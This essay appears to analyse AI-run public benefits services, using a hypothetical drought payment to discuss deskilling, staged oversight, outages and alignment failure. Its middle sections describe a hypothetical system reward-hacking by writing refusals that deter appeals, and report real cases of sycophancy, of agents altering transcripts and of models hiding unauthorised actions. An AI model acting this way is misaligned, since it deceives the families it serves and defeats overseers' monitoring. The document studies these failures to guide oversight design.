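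The researchers also argue that organisations can't "skip the struggle" of learning to do their job, just as a tennis player can't get Roger Federer's forehand by transplant. An organisation that had to prove its worth develops a shared purpose, which helps it resist pressures such as politicians handing out its jobs to supporters. Their case studies and international comparisons are good evidence that copied institutions often fail, but weaker evidence that struggle is what makes the others succeed.

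One of their cases, a World Bank irrigation project in Nepal, suggests that the drought district may already have working local institutions. The project promised large benefits because, according to the loan documents, the valley had no irrigation. A delay allowed time for another survey, which found 32 working irrigation schemes run by farmers. The drought district probably also has people who settle land disputes and know whose crops have failed, even if no ministry has a list of them. A government that hired some of them could build on their knowledge and experience.

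### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas and removes them before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

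Researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

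The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but it was largest at the two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

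Forgetting what an adenoma looks like is also an unlikely explanation, because these doctors had more than 27 years' experience on average and only three months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to the software may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

If so, the effect might wear off, and a Norwegian trial gives some reason to think it does. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors performed about the same throughout. The seven less experienced ones found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 percent of patients at first, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent after it was removed. After the researchers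 adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did far more of the final examinations than others, the final rate was no better than the first (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Using AI had apparently neither harmed the doctors' skills nor taught them anything lasting, although the researchers had expected them to learn. The estimate is imprecise, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

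The results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. At the start of an outage, staff would be in roughly the position of the Polish doctors, and they might recover after some weeks of working by hand. That is fairly good news for an office that once did the work itself, but it doesn't help the drought district much, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

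Other doctors raised the problem of trainees in letters to the journal that published the Polish study. In one, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who wait for the software's markings may never learn to search as experts do. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who rely on AI for one task may simply pay more attention to other tasks. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. The Polish researchers replied that evidence on less experienced doctors was still scarce and that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses.

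*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses. Only one of its nine main studies, the Polish one, measured how well doctors worked unaided after using AI. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian researchers followed people who had learned the job with AI from the first day, so this work still provides no direct evidence on never-skilling.

### Utah's first hundred patients

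A government might try to avoid the problem by trusting the AI gradually. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

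Utah set similar stages for AI systems that renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must review the first 250 requests to a company called Legion before any prescription goes out, and the AI's decisions must match the doctor's in more than 98 percent of them. The doctor reviews the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the required match rate rises to more than 99 percent.

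The first stage allows Legion at most four disagreements, and the second allows nine. An AI that disagreed with doctors in 2 percent of all cases would pass the first stage about 44 percent of the time, but the second stage only about 0.5 percent of the time. The larger second stage therefore provides most of the protection against a system that is slightly worse than Utah requires.

Both stages use the doctor's own judgement as the standard. If a clerk who had never assessed a drought claim agreed with the AI 99 percent of the time, that would mostly show that the clerk was copying it. But Utah's method doesn't need many professionals. At five minutes each, Legion's 1,250 reviews would take about 104 hours. A country with very few doctors could spare that time, or it could pay foreign doctors to do the reviews.

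Keeping the later checks meaningful is harder. Utah's doctors learned to prescribe before these pilots existed, and they can maintain their judgement by treating other patients. If AI took over most routine prescribing, the weekly sample might eventually be the only routine prescribing the reviewers saw. For the drought payment, foreign agronomists could check the first hundred claims, but somebody would still have to know enough to check a sample ten years later.

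Utah also has professionals who can object. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the company Doctronic had been renewing prescriptions for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure since January 2026. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and said that the state valued their expertise.

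Licensed professions sometimes resist competition, so the letter does not prove that the pilot was unsafe. But a state without a similar board would have nobody in a position to write such a letter.

### How AI could help an office to form

Never-skilling is a loss only if somebody would otherwise have learned the job, and in the drought district nobody was going to. An AI service might bring in the first people to learn it. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight AI services in farming, health, education and law across seven countries. They interviewed 17 people who had built or helped run the services, and concluded that human resources mattered more to safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. The interviewees had some reason to stress the value of their work, and two of the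 four researchers had helped build three of the services. But the finding is plausible, because somebody has to decide what counts as a right answer. The drought payment would need people to write its rules and check its early decisions, and the ministry could keep them on after the launch.

AI can also help officials do work they have little training for. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes an internal control office in the health department of Brazil's Federal District, where staff trained in health care had to write legal decisions in disciplinary cases. Gomes designed a 20-hour course on using free AI tools safely, and the staff took it. The average time to process a case fell by 18.2 percent in 2024, from almost 18 days in 2023. At a second office in another department, it fell by 50 percent in 2025, and the staff produced 85 percent more technical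 reports. In that second office, a person had to review every AI-assisted draft.

The author taught the course, managed both offices and signed the institutional report on the first. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain some or all of the improvement. The figures measure speed and volume rather than quality and, above all, cannot show whether the staff learned any law. A nurse who drafts a sound legal decision with a chatbot may understand the next case better, or may still be unable to handle it without the chatbot.

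The time AI saves can build staff skills if an office uses it for harder work, as Brazilian teachers did when software marked their students' essays. A ministry with forty staff would have plenty of such work, but it could cut posts instead.

The most useful thing the AI might leave behind is its case files. After five seasons, the ministry would have a file on every claim in a district that had never kept any, and a new clerk could practise on old cases, much as Bainbridge's operators would on a simulator. But the files would contain the AI's decisions, which may be wrong, so a clerk who studied them would learn its mistakes too. Claims that auditors had checked in the field would make much better teaching material. Auditing 150 refusals a year, plus some approvals, would provide a few hundred reliable examples within two years.

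A blunter reply is that the human skill may no longer be worth its cost. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 percent, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. Current models are much stronger, so adding a half-trained official to every decision could easily make the average decision worse. But the trial used written case descriptions, and their quality depends on whoever examined the patient or the field. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained to use AI critically, so a little training may not make someone a good supervisor.

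AI also doesn't always make up for the skills people lose. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with the software on, compared with 28.4 percent before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. One side of the argument about the study, as given in an expert reaction from the Science Media Centre, is "who cares if more cancer is identified", but these figures don't make it clear that the doctors identified more with AI.

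### Clerks with the AI switched off

A government could design the drought payment so that clerks learn from it. If 10,000 families apply, the system could pick 200 of them at random for a clerk, who would visit each field and decide the claim before seeing the AI's answer. One clerk making five visits a day would need forty working days, so the ministry would probably need two clerks to finish before the families ploughed. It could pay a family if either the clerk or the AI approved the claim, so that nobody lost money by being part of a clerk's training. The clerks would see mostly ordinary cases, as trainees in an office do, and someone from the capital could revisit the fields where they and the AI disagreed.

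Such a scheme would cost wages and some mistaken payments, and nobody knows whether it would produce competent officials. A government could find out by introducing the AI service in some districts before others, choosing them by lottery as Andhra Pradesh did with its smartcards. Once a year, clerks in both groups would decide the same claims without AI, after field visits had established the right answers. If clerks who had worked without AI were right 80 percent of the time and clerks who had worked with it 70 percent, about 290 test decisions from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though in practice it would take more because one clerk's decisions tend to resemble each other. The Polish study covered only three months after the software was introduced. This one would have to run for several years to distinguish clerks who had become less attentive from clerks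 who lacked the skill.

If a country has no human-run offices to compare with the AI, the government would have to set up a few. They would be slower and more expensive than the AI, but they would give the country some officials who had done the work themselves.

Recruitment figures would give an earlier warning. A ministry can track how many posts it advertises, how many trainees it takes on and how long they stay, before and after it introduces the AI. If recruitment falls, the AI is probably replacing the institution that might have formed. Recruitment could also rise while clerks get worse at making decisions without the AI, in which case the ministry is hiring people to supervise a system they don't understand.

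## How would an alignment failure differ from an outage or an error?

A supervisor who doesn't understand an AI system can still see that it has stopped, and field visits to a random sample of the families it has refused will usually find its mistakes. An alignment failure is harder to catch because the system may be improving on every measure the ministry tracks.

### A refusal that nobody appeals

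Suppose the drought payment system writes its own refusal messages. The ministry wants it to settle claims quickly and fairly, but fairness is hard to measure, so the supplier trains the system on a score instead. The system earns a point for every claim that closes within a month and loses that point if the family appeals. During training it tries many wordings, and those that earn more points become more likely.

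At first, when the system wrongly refuses a mother's claim, it tells her that satellite images showed green plants in her field on 3 March, and that she can call a number within thirty days if this is wrong. After some months of training, it thanks her for applying, tells her that a careful assessment found her claim outside this season's criteria, and invites her to apply again next year. The new message is polite and contains no false statement about the rules, but it gives her nothing to dispute, and the appeal instructions are behind a web link that her basic phone can't open.

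If the system wrongly refuses 1,000 families a season, perhaps 300 of them would have appealed after the old message and 40 after the new one. The ministry's figures would show faster decisions and 87 percent fewer appeals from these families. Nobody at the ministry or the supplier asked for this, and the model need not be hostile to farmers to produce it. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for detecting it, describes it as a growing problem with AI agents.

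The damage would be worse if the points also shaped the decisions. Besides refusing the families least able to complain, the system would learn to pay those likely to complain, whether or not they had lost a crop, so the same cause would produce both exclusion and inclusion errors.

A human office with a target for closed cases can fail in the same way, as clerks learn which phrases get people to leave. But each clerk has to learn this separately, and some will refuse or tell a journalist. A single model can send the new message to every district on the same day.

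If the minister privately wanted fewer appeals, the system would be doing what the minister intended, and the fault would be political. Outsiders could find this hard to distinguish from an alignment failure, and a ministry that saves money on every refusal has little reason to look closely.

### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,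 that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed pleased. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company finished the release on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

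User ratings played the same role here as closed claims do in the drought example. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. The refusal message also exploits a quirk, since people seldom contest a decision given without a reason.

OpenAI caught its mistake quickly, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and users can often tell when a chatbot praises a bad idea. A mother who is refused a service sees a single message that looks like any other refusal.

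### Logs, restarts and old decisions

The table compares how the three kinds of failure would affect the drought payment. It assumes an alignment failure like the one above, in which training has rewarded behaviour that also hides the problem. Some alignment failures would be easier to spot.

| | Outage | Silent error | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it visible? | Yes, at once | To many of the people it harms, but seldom in the statistics | Hardly, because the system's behaviour reduces the complaints that would reveal it |
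| How widely does it spread? | To everything that shares the data centre, network or supplier | To claims that share the faulty rule or data | To every service whose model had the same training |
| Can officials trust the system's logs and explanations? | Usually, up to the moment it stopped | The logs are accurate records of decisions based on wrong facts | Logs that separate software keeps, probably, but not the model's own explanations |
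| Does restarting or updating cure it? | Often, if backups survive | An update that corrects the rule or data does | A restart does not, and an update may not |
| Must the ministry reopen past decisions? | Rarely, though a backlog builds up | Yes, those that the fault affected | Possibly all of them since the training changed |

How far the logs can be trusted depends on what writes them. Ordinary software can record which data arrived, which message went out and when. A model can also write down why it refused a claim, but training that rewards closing claims may also reward explanations that sound final.

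The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, and warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test in July 2026, outside investigators evaluated transcripts and found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of them (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). A ministry would therefore want to keep its record of messages and appeals on a system that the model cannot change.

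Developers would also like to examine a model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team works on this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic already runs monitors based on its interpretability tools, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A ministry that rents a model from a foreign company can't run such monitors itself, so it would depend on the supplier to run them and report the results.

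Restarting the drought system would load the same model, with the same behaviour. Going back to an earlier version would work if the supplier had kept one from before the training went wrong, as OpenAI had. Retraining is less certain to work, because if the supplier penalised the messages an auditor had objected to, the model might learn to phrase them in ways the auditor would miss. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with the tests AI companies publish, since it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests.

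Restoring an earlier version doesn't correct past decisions either. If a bad satellite image caused the wrong refusals, the ministry could recheck the villages in that image. If training had taught the system to refuse families unlikely to appeal, no single fact would identify the wronged families, and officials might have to reopen every refusal since the training changed. Most of the wronged families would have missed the deadline to appeal, so the ministry would need to waive it. It might also find that it had paid some families only because they were likely to complain, and would then have to decide whether to ask for the money back.

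### One model in every ministry

A government that builds services on AI without first building a bureaucracy has good reasons to use one model everywhere. A small team can manage one contract more easily than six, and once services share identity and payment systems, adding another costs little. The drought payment, the tax helpline and the clinics' advice line might all run on the same model, so a flaw in its training would affect them all. If the ministry also used the model to sort appeals, families would be appealing to the same system that had refused them.

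A second model from another company may not catch the first one's mistakes, because different companies' models make many of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models using three sets of data. Two came from public rankings that put the same multiple-choice questions to many models. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford University's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

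Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Real pairs matched 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten options, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or built on the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

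These figures don't apply directly to the drought payment. A claim has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The ministry would need to know how often the second model is wrong about the claims the first got wrong.

The CV test is closer to that question. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about one in five got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates, so this is not an error rate, but a second or even a tenth opinion may do little to help someone the first model ranked low.

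Suppose the ministry's main model wrongly refuses 500 families, and another company's model, which is wrong about one claim in twenty, rechecks them. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the second model would repeat about 25 of the refusals and catch 475. If it repeated half of them, because both models relied on the same satellite images and had learned from similar text, it would catch 250. That would still be a useful check for the price, but the ministry could badly overestimate the safety of its system if it assumed the models' mistakes were unrelated.

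Kim and colleagues also found that when they used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. But simulated firms made the best hires when they used each AI company's latest model, even though those models' errors were more alike. A ministry might therefore do better with two strong models that share some mistakes than with a strong one and a weak one that share few.

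The study covers only multiple-choice questions and numerical ratings. Its measure treats all wrong answers as equally tempting, so some of the agreement may come from misleading questions. It also measures mistakes, so it can't show whether models from different companies would learn the same unintended goals. That seems plausible if the ministry caused the problem, because two suppliers who both trained their models on closed claims would be pushing them towards the same sort of message. This would be a common-mode failure, like the loss of phone payments in Khartoum.

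### When a state stops needing its citizens

A state could also stop serving its citizens while every one of its AI systems did what officials intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three can't run without people's work. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and the paper argues that this need is part of why governments built schools and extended political rights.

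If AI did more of the work, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Leaders who kept people in important roles would lose out to rivals who replaced those people with AI, and companies that had grown rich from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose control of their societies this way, without any AI system seizing power, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

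Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run by AI with historical rentier states, whose governments live largely on oil or similar income. These governments have less need to tax their people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. They accept that a state run by AI might provide better services with less petty corruption. But its citizens would find its decisions harder to understand or challenge, and it would have fewer officials and police officers who could refuse an order.

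The drought district already has little influence over its government because it pays hardly any tax. An office there would employ local people who could warn the capital, stall or refuse to carry out an unjust instruction, and a government that skips the office never hires them. But the payment might give families something to demand from a government that had never done anything for them. The government of a poor country would probably also still need its taxpayers, because the largest AI companies are foreign and it can't count on taxing their profits.

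The comparison with oil is suggestive at best. Norway remained a responsive democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong public institutions. If so, the danger comes from getting the income before the institutions. Leapfrogging with AI would similarly put AI services before the institutions.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and leave out resistance. As Jedlička reads their scenario, each change reinforces the next, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that real societies debate, organise and push back, often before a technology has done what they fear, much as a rumour can break a healthy bank. Jedlička does not find this entirely reassuring, because fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI itself arrives.

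Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because economic pressure would weaken politics and culture too. Neither paper tests its claims against data. Jedlička's objection is stronger in countries where many civil servants would lose their jobs to AI and could strike. A district that never had an office has no such workers, so the resistance would have to come from the families.

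### How likely is an alignment failure?

The refusal example could happen with technology that suppliers already sell. OpenAI made a similar mistake despite having far more testers than a poor ministry could hire. If a government trains a message-writing system on closed claims and checks nothing else, something like the example is probably more likely than not to happen over several years. A government that uses fixed rules, or never trains its system on appeals, runs much less risk, although a general-purpose model still has whatever habits it picked up in its developer's training.

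Deliberate concealment is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents during security testing in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The company blames its own security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Closing claims is also a narrow task, but the models in those incidents were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a system that can only read claims and send messages would have far fewer ways to hide what it does.

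Governments may not keep their systems that limited. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of officials from several countries writes that AI is moving from answering questions to pursuing goals with more autonomy, and that its capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. Most OECD members are rich countries, whose governments have more staff to work on this than most others do.

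It isn't clear whether most failures will be of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* discusses whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. For a benefits service, a hot mess would mostly mean silent errors, which random field checks can find. Such checks would also find the discouraging refusals, because auditors would inspect the fields rather than count appeals.

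Nobody can reliably estimate the wider risk of people losing control of AI. Cotra, who thinks the risk deserves much better evidence, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring it and that it is hard to set confident limits on it even for the next few months. The lack of a known case in a benefits system is little reassurance, because few such services exist and many governments do not evaluate their AI. The evidence for gradual disempowerment is so far mostly argument and analogy, and a ministry facing drought could reasonably give it little weight compared with this year's harvest.

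### Is safety a luxury?

Some people think poor countries should leave AI safety to rich ones. In their view, a government with too few nurses should put its limited staff and money into nursing and worry about uncertain risks later. Gill's advice in the *World Development Report 2026* is similar.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, dispute this view. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each strategy's emphasis on development and on safety. All thirteen countries' strategies rated high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high on safety, and six rated low. The risks discussed in the documents were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and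 lost jobs. The documents contained little about unaccountable power, dependence on foreign technology or the behaviour of more capable systems.

Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources explain part of this, but argue that safety is not a luxury, for two reasons. First, African countries already face harms from AI, including disinformation and the misuse of surveillance. Second, the choice between safety and development comes partly from politics, because optimistic speeches play down the difficulties and large technology companies help decide which issues governments take up.

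The researchers' evidence shows more about what governments say than what they do, and two people's ratings of a few dozen documents are a rough measure. The harms the researchers name are real, but most are not alignment failures, so a minister could act on all of them and still buy a badly trained benefits system. The researchers quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", which is a reasonable position on most AI risks for a country with a severe shortage of nurses.

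It is less reasonable when the government is about to buy the drought payment system, because the ministry decides what the system is rewarded for and can change that at very little cost before signing the contract. The supplier could train the system on refusals that a field visit confirmed, instead of refusals that nobody appealed. The ministry would have to pay for the visits, and a few hundred a season would give the supplier a small set of examples, but families would no longer lose payments because the system had learned to keep them from appealing.

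## How much fallback capacity would an alignment failure require?

Training the drought system on field visits would make an alignment failure less likely, but the ministry also needs a plan for the month after its auditors find one. It would have to stop the system, keep benefits going without it, and find the people the system had wronged. The number of officials needed depends on the size of the service, so the following example uses invented figures for a larger service than the drought payment.

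### 300,000 decisions a month

Suppose that, ten years after the first drought payment, the ministry's AI also decides pensions, school grants and hospital fee waivers for the whole country. It makes 300,000 decisions a month. The ministry has 60 officials who can decide cases by hand. Each case takes 20 minutes, and each official works 140 hours a month.

Deciding every case by hand would take 100,000 hours a month, or about 714 officials. The 60 officials in post could decide 25,200 cases a month, about 8 percent of the total.

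Most cases don't need a decision that month if the ministry has a default rule for what happens when nobody can decide a case. The ministry can repeat last month's pension, and a school grant can often wait until next term. If default rules cover 85 percent of the cases, officials have to decide only the other 45,000, which takes 15,000 hours, or about 107 officials. The ministry would be 47 officials short, leaving 19,800 urgent cases undecided every month.

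A three-month outage would therefore need about 320 staff-months of work. Once the system was running again, it could clear the cases that had waited.

An alignment failure would require the same 107 officials while the system is off, plus far more capacity to recheck its past decisions. If the fault went unseen for six months, the system would have made 1.8 million decisions that nobody could trust. Rechecking a decision is quicker than making one because a file already exists. At 10 minutes each, the rechecks would take 300,000 hours, or about 2,140 staff-months. The 60 officials would need three years, doing nothing else, and some of the pensioners would have died by then. The system could not help with the backlog until the ministry had good reason to trust it again.

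The recheck would cost only about $535,000, or 30 cents a decision, if an official costs $250 a month. The ministry could hire 200 temporary clerks and finish in eleven months, but the clerks would have no experience deciding claims. Only the 60 officials could train them and check their work, and they were already too few for the urgent cases.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest alone.

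| Assumption | Starting figure | Plausible range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are urgent | 15 percent | 5 to 100 percent | 36 to 714 officials |
| Time to decide a case | 20 minutes | 10 to 40 minutes | 54 to 214 officials |
| Hours an official works in a month | 140 | 160 to 120 | 94 to 125 officials |
| Time the fault goes unseen | 6 months | 1 to 54 months | 360 to 19,300 staff-months of rechecking |
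| Time to recheck a decision | 10 minutes | 5 to 84 minutes | 1,070 to 18,000 staff-months of rechecking |

The share of urgent cases matters most for keeping the service open. A ministry can lower that share by writing better default rules, at least for benefits. A medical advice line has no such option, since a mother whose child has a fever can't use last month's advice. People would have to handle nearly all of its cases.

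The amount of rechecking depends mostly on how long the fault goes unnoticed. The upper figure of 54 months is roughly how long Australia took to stop Robodebt. If the 60 officials spent a full year only on rechecking, they would get through about 605,000 decisions, or two months' worth. So this ministry would have to notice the fault within about two months to be able to correct the decisions within a year.

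Detecting an alignment failure early takes much less staff time than dealing with it late. Two auditors making five visits a day each could visit 150 randomly chosen refused families a month. Suppose that 2 percent of refusals are normally wrong and that bad training raises this to 7.5 percent. If the ministry investigates whenever the auditors find seven or more wrong refusals, it has about a 94 percent chance of detecting the change in any given month, and about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month. Finding the fault after one month instead of six saves almost 1,800 staff-months. These visits would miss wrong payments, so a ministry that wants to catch those needs to sample approvals too.

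The 84 minutes in the last row is the time for a field visit, assuming an official makes five in a seven-hour day. Ten minutes is realistic only if the file contains evidence that an official can judge at a desk. Otherwise, someone has to go to the village, which takes more than eight times as long.

The ministry could also recheck only refusals. If those were 30 percent of decisions, the work would fall from 2,140 staff-months to about 640. People would keep money that the system had wrongly paid them, which seems acceptable, especially given the harm to Dutch parents when their tax office reclaimed whole years of allowance.

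### What the fallback has to contain

An official and a named deputy need written authority to switch the system off. The auditors' seven wrong refusals could be the trigger, so that neither has to persuade the minister first. They also need the means to do it, and a foreign supplier may hold the only switch to the model itself. The ministry can get round this by having the mobile money company accept payment files only from an official, not directly from the AI. The official can then stop the system's decisions from taking effect without asking the supplier. The switch should also be somewhere the system cannot access.

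An official will hesitate to switch off the AI if that also stops 200,000 pensions, so the default rules have to exist beforehand. These rules need more thought for an alignment failure than for an outage, because repeating last month's payments would also repeat six months of wrong refusals. The ministry would need a payment list from before the training changed, so it should keep dated lists for a year or more. People who applied since then would need provisional payments, with checks afterwards, as in a long outage.

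The trained people are the expensive part. The calculation of how many are needed assumes that they can still decide a case in 20 minutes, but unused skills decay. At 40 minutes per case, the ministry would need 214 officials instead of 107.

The fallback also needs records that the AI did not write and cannot change: the claim as the family entered it, the satellite image or bank record, the message sent, and the payment. At 100 kilobytes a case, a month of records would take up 30 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, so I can't think of a good reason not to keep them.

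Last, the ministry needs a test for switching the system back on. The supplier will say that it has fixed the fault, and may believe it. The ministry could have the repaired system decide a few hundred cases that auditors had already settled in the field and that the supplier had never seen, without acting on the decisions. By the same arithmetic as the audits, 150 right answers out of 150 suggest an error rate below 2 percent, and 300 out of 300 suggest one below 1 percent. The ministry should also run the test on the faulty version, because if that version passes too, the test cannot show that the fault is fixed. ChatGPT's flattering update, for example, passed OpenAI's tests.

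### When the supplier withdraws

A government can also lose a system that works well. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, including its Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon had insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing agency were ending their use of Claude, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

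The State Department had one of the easiest jobs, replacing the model behind its internal chatbot, and finished in less than two weeks. But the replacement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was an older model, and the chatbot's knowledge cutoff moved back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

The Pentagon took much longer, about seven months. It had given itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks. In mid-March its chief AI officer said that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the tools it was using in military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September a senior official, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move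 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its deadline, according to the South Korean site iNews24.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that installing a new model was quicker than rebuilding everything connected to the old one and getting security approval for the replacement. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. A visible outage may therefore lead to errors that nobody is looking for.

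Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, told reporters that the move had "been great" and that users preferred the new models, but he had a strong interest in saying so. He also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. That admission is more persuasive because it reflects badly on his own department.

In August a district judge ruled that the governmentwide ban and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, which rested on a separate law (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). By late October the government's purchasing agency was offering civilian agencies Claude at a 40 percent discount, as FedScoop's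 *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports, so those that had removed it in the spring could buy it back.

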